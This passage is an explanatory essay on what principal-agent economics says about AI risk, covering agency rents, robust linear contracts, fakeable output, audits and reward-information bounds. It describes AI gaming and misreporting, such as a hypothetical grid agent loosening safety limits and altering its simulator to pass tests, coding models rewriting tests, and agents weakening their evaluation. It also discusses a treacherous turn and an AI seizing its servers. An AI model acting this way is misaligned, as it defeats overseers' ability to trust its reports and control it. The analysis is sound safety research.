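Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario requires enormous rents. He said that it doesn't, and that ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, leaving people to share the world with a powerful competitor. He thought people would still be better off in absolute terms unless a conflict followed. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer unless it leads to conflict.

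Suppose people produce 100 without AI and 400 with it, and AI systems keep 160 of that as rents. People now have 240, more than twice what they had, but AI systems control 40 per cent of the total. Agency theory can help explain the 160 in rents, but it can't predict what the AI systems will do with them. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer. The employer's loss is terrible, but it isn't an agency rent.

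Hanson and Christiano agree that rents are how AI systems could become rich, so the size of the rents still matters. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and to fall if many similar AI systems compete for the work. They also note that a system may be unable to save anything if people switch it off after each task. Rauba and colleagues use a broader measure, "agency loss", the gap between what the principal intended and what the system did. It includes harm that doesn't benefit the agent.

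### Actions the principal doesn't foresee

Carlier and Davidson also consider an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any person and pursues a simple goal in a way its designers never imagined. Most agency models exclude this danger by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they can't be used to rule it out, even though the loss occurs during the delegated task itself.

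When asked about a hypothetical AI system that controls the climate, the economist Daniel Garrett described a principal who rewards the agent for lowering carbon dioxide emissions and thinks that capturing carbon is the only way to do it. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would kill everyone, the principal "could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". Garrett suggests that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion is so immediate.

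Carlier and Davidson doubt that more models of unawareness would help. In one existing model, an employer doesn't know that a worker can raise short-run performance in a way that later harms the employer. The assumptions imply that the worker will do this and the employer will suffer. The disagreement is about whether developers of advanced AI would overlook a catastrophic action, and any answer in a model would be an assumption.

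Hanson disagreed in comments on Carlier and Davidson's essay. He argued that principals in ordinary life often fail to foresee what their agents can do, so economists would have good reason to add anything important that existing models were missing. He pointed out that supply and demand is also a simple model whose conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. He denied claiming that the research is strong evidence against high rents, and said his point was about who bears the burden of argument. Carlier and Davidson conceded in reply that the scenario requires unawareness on a much larger scale than usual, which counts against it to some extent. But they thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

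### Principals who are less rational than their agents

After an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that this is because economists are usually interested in cases where the agent makes the mistakes, such as when a sophisticated firm exploits the mistakes of the people it deals with.

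Hanson replied in another discussion that models of less rational principals do exist and don't show huge additional rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, he linked to a list of search results and three papers, but the reader reported that the principal in all three was at least as rational as the agent. This leaves his claim unsupported. The count of two is also weak evidence, because Carlier and Davidson didn't explain how they searched and their work dates from 2020. Two papers from 2026, discussed below, study principals who are weaker in particular ways.

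Carlier and Davidson also argue that agency models are brittle, because small changes in their assumptions can reverse their conclusions. In models of costly falsification, for example, the best contract can deter all faking when the cost of faking is proportional to its size, but may allow some when the cost is convex. A commenter on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* dismisses a similar objection as a generic excuse for ignoring research, since nobody can test every combination of assumptions. Because of this brittleness, modest rents in models of human employment are little evidence of modest rents from AI, and an alarming result would be equally hard to generalise, though brittleness does not show that a theory is wrong.

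### Contracts that nobody can enforce

Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* gives a different reason to doubt Hanson's conclusion. Real child monarchs have fared badly with capable advisers. Richard III was supposed to protect Edward V of England, but deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions that punish serious abuses. If so, Hanson's reassurance depends on institutions that can also detect and punish abuses by powerful AI.

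The examples show that agency can fail catastrophically, but not that more capable agents make this more likely. A comment on Armstrong's essay points out that the useful comparison would be between how often advisers deposed child monarchs and how often they deposed adult ones. Another comment notes that a model in which everyone is perfectly rational can't show what happens when agents become smarter.

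Carlier and Davidson accept that most agency research assumes enforceable contracts. They consider this assumption reasonable if AI systems are about as smart as people, or if people can use powerful AI to enforce the contracts. They add that people would quickly notice if they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using those systems. Readers objected that an AI system might cooperate until it was too powerful to stop, and that people might tolerate small losses while the benefits were large.

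Two parties sometimes cooperate without enforcement because both want to keep working together. Carlier and Davidson doubt that this would help with an AI system too powerful for the police or army to restrain, because such a system might have little to gain from cooperating with people. A developer training a model is in a better position than either party to an ordinary contract because it can change the model's parameters directly. It keeps this advantage only while it controls the training process and every copy of the model.

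### A guarantee against unknown actions

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) gives the strongest economic answer to the problem of unforeseen actions. In its model, the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and can't assign probabilities to the rest, so the principal judges each contract by its worst possible result. A simple contract can still guarantee a good result.

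Suppose that one known action produces output worth 10 on average and costs the agent 1, and the principal gives the agent half of all output. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The agent could take the known action and gain 5 − 1 = 4. If it chooses another action, that action must be worth at least 4 to it.
2. No action costs less than zero, so the agent's pay must average at least 4.
3. The principal keeps as much as it pays the agent, so it also receives at least 4 on average.

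The principal doesn't need to know what the agent actually does. More generally, if the agent receives a share α of the output, and the known action produces Y at cost c, the principal is guaranteed

((1 − α)/α) · (αY − c).

The best share is √(c/Y), or about 32 per cent here, which guarantees the principal 4.68. If the principal were certain that the agent had no other productive action, it could offer 10 per cent and keep 9. Without that certainty, the same offer would guarantee the principal nothing, because the agent would gain nothing from the known action and could prefer one that is nearly worthless to the principal.

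Other contracts can also provide guarantees, but Carroll proves that none guarantees more than the best linear one. For example, suppose the principal pays 5 whenever output reaches 8. If the known action always produces 10, it still gives the agent 4. But the agent may have a free action that produces 8 slightly more than 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. The agent would choose that action, leaving the principal with only about 2.4. A linear contract avoids this because the agent can't earn more without producing more for the principal.

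Carroll also considers whether the principal could learn what the agent can do by offering a menu of contracts. A principal who knew all of the agent's actions could get a better guarantee, but letting the agent choose from a menu doesn't improve the guarantee. A single unknown action is enough to produce the worst case, so the result doesn't depend on the agent having implausibly many options.

The guarantee is even better in training, where rewards cost the developer nothing. If the developer gives a reward of α for each unit of output and keeps all the output, the same argument guarantees an average output of at least

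Y − c/α.

This is 9 when α is 1 and 9.9 when α is 10. The argument also covers harmful actions nobody foresaw, provided the measure of output subtracts the harm. The principal in the climate example would have been safe if the reward had depended on everything people value and not only on emissions. The argument still assumes that the model acts to maximise its reward, which training may not achieve.

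### What happens when the agent can fake output

The guarantee depends on the principal rewarding true output. Suppose instead that the principal pays half of whatever output it sees, and the agent can make worthless work look like output of 10 at no cost. The agent gains 5 by faking, more than the 4 it gets from the known action, while the principal pays 5 and receives nothing. If the agent can fake output of 100, the principal loses 50. A developer who gives rewards in training loses no money, but its guaranteed output still falls to zero.

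A lower limit on the cost of faking can restore the guarantee. Suppose each unit of fake output costs the agent at least k. If the developer sets the reward α equal to k, faking brings no net gain, so whatever the agent does is worth at most α times its true output. It could still gain αY − c by taking the known action. Its true output must therefore average at least

Y − c/k.

With Y at 10 and c at 1, the guarantee is 8.75 when k is 0.8, 5 when k is 0.2 and zero when k is 0.1. Honest work also costs 0.1 per unit, so in this example the developer has a guarantee only if faking a unit of output costs more than producing one. If faking costs less, no reward based on displayed output can help, because the agent can imitate the results of the known honest action instead of taking it.

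The developer no longer needs to list every action the agent might take, but it must know the lowest cost at which the agent could fake output, including by methods nobody has discovered. If the developer sets α at 0.2 and the agent finds a way to fake output at 0.05 per unit, the agent gains 0.15 from each fake unit and will produce as many as it can.

A trustworthy audit would solve this problem. The developer could audit one piece of work in ten at random and reward only the true output it found there, at ten times the usual rate. The agent's average reward for true output would be unchanged, and fakes would earn nothing. The developer wouldn't need to know how the agent might fake its work, but the audit would have to reveal the truth whatever the agent did. If the agent could fool the audit, the cost of doing so would replace k.

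The guarantee also depends on enforcement, because it assumes that no action benefits the agent apart from its pay. If some unknown action gives the agent a private benefit worth 7, the guarantee at a reward of 0.8 falls from 8.75 to 10 − (1 + 7)/0.8 = 0. The developer could compensate by raising the reward, but a reward above k would make faking profitable. Carroll acknowledges that the model doesn't suit situations in which the agent might steal all the output. An AI system that could take over its own servers would be such a case.

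### How much information a safe reward requires

If output doesn't include everything the principal values, the principal could try to add what is missing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much information this would take when the agent is extremely capable. Its designer is a weak principal in that it can communicate only a limited amount about its preferences. The agent knows the environment and maximises the fixed reward it was given, which depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

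The paper's example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The first action exploits a gap in the reward, and the second falsifies an audit. A designer who knew about both actions could forbid them, but there may be too many others to list.

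The main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the reward must contain about the designer's true preferences if results are to stay above a safety threshold T:

information ≥ (1/p) · D(T, v).

Here v is roughly the average true value that a capable agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities T and v, and it grows as v approaches zero. p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome. The reward needs to identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes, because the first one may turn out to be impossible.

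With T at 0.5, v at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. A developer could easily collect that much data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that realistic figures are far larger, because describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the reward might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The danger depends on these figures, which are rough guesses.

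The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The paper relaxes this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. A real model may generalise much more widely from what it has learned about human preferences. In the theorem, "catastrophe" means any result below the threshold, which the designer can set as high as the best value expected from a system that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences.

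The same paper proves that, under a mild condition, even a reward that contains very little information can improve on the uninformed system if a KL penalty, as in RLHF, keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour. The theorem shows that a suitable reward and penalty exist, but not how a developer could find them.

### Agents that weaken their own evaluation

Wang and Huang assume a fixed evaluation in their main results, but they also consider what happens when a capable agent can make its evaluation worse. They call ordinary reward hacking the Goodhart regime, and a developer can respond to it by evaluating more aspects of the work. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent uses some of its resources to produce work that is harder to assess, and it may undermine the evaluation faster than the developer can improve it.

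Wang and Huang assume that an evaluation never covers more of the work's quality as the agent becomes more capable, and may cover less. Their reason is that more capable agents produce more complex work. This is plausible for long research reports or large programs, but not for all work. A small program can check a formal mathematical proof no matter how capable its author is, and they acknowledge that formal verification may be able to cover every dimension of quality.

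From this assumption, together with the possibility of deliberate manipulation, they make two conjectures:

- **Capability threshold:** Below some level of capability B*, the agent spends nothing on weakening the evaluation. Above it, the agent spends something.
- **Capability trap:** The principal's welfare rises with capability up to B*, but may fall over some range above it.

They present the second conjecture as an economic version of Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. In their account, the agent's goals don't change. As it becomes more capable, it gains less from extra work, and manipulation eventually becomes the better use of its resources.

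Wang and Huang say they have not proved either conjecture. They still need to show that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily with capability, so that the agent crosses the threshold only once. A more basic gap is that, in their model, removing a dimension from the evaluation lowers the weight the agent gives it, so the highest total the agent can achieve never rises.

Suppose there are three dimensions, each with an effective weight of 1 if the evaluation covers it and 0.5 if not. With output equal to √e and 3 units of effort, the agent's best total is 2.60 when the evaluation covers two dimensions and 2.12 when it covers one. The agent would lose by weakening the evaluation even if doing so were free. It would need some other benefit to manipulate the evaluation, such as a higher score when the evaluator can't see faults. Wang and Huang refer to a "gaming payoff" that grows with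 capability, but their model includes no source for it.

The conjectures could still be true of a model that included such a payoff. Wang and Huang suggest testing them by measuring how much agents manipulate their evaluations as they become more capable. The test would need to distinguish deliberate manipulation from work that is simply more complicated, since both make evaluation harder.

### Which cost falls faster?

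The guarantee for fakeable output shows how a capability trap could arise even if the evaluation gets no weaker. Suppose each increase in capability doubles the output that the agent can honestly produce at a cost of 1, so the cost per unit of honest output halves. The table compares two possibilities for the cost of faking, assuming the developer knows this cost and sets the reward to match it.

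| Honest output at a cost of 1 | Honest cost per unit | Faking cost, if it halves each time | Guaranteed output | Faking cost, if it falls to a quarter each time | Guaranteed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8.75 | 0.8 | 8.75 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 35 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 80 | 0.0125 | 0.1 | 70 | 0.0125 | 0 |

If the costs of honest work and faking fall at the same rate, a more capable agent is always better for the developer. If the cost of faking falls faster, the guarantee first rises and then disappears. The pass-fail test described earlier becomes less valuable as the cost of faking falls, but that model holds the agent's true quality fixed, so it omits the benefit of a lower cost of honest work.

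Greater capability could make faking more or less likely. A coding model that can easily fix a fault has little reason to rewrite the tests, while one that can't fix it may have no other way to earn the reward. But a more capable model may discover fakes that a weaker one would miss. Developers can make faking harder by isolating their tests or by using other AI systems to look for tricks, as long as those systems are reliable.

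As agents become more capable, whether faking or honest work gets easier faster probably depends on the task. If a program can check the whole result, as with a formal proof, faking may stay hard however capable the agent becomes. But a capable agent may learn to write convincing arguments sooner than correct ones when people must judge a long argument about an unfamiliar subject. The studies of cheating described earlier didn't measure how hard both faking and honest work were for the same models, so they can't show which gets easier faster.
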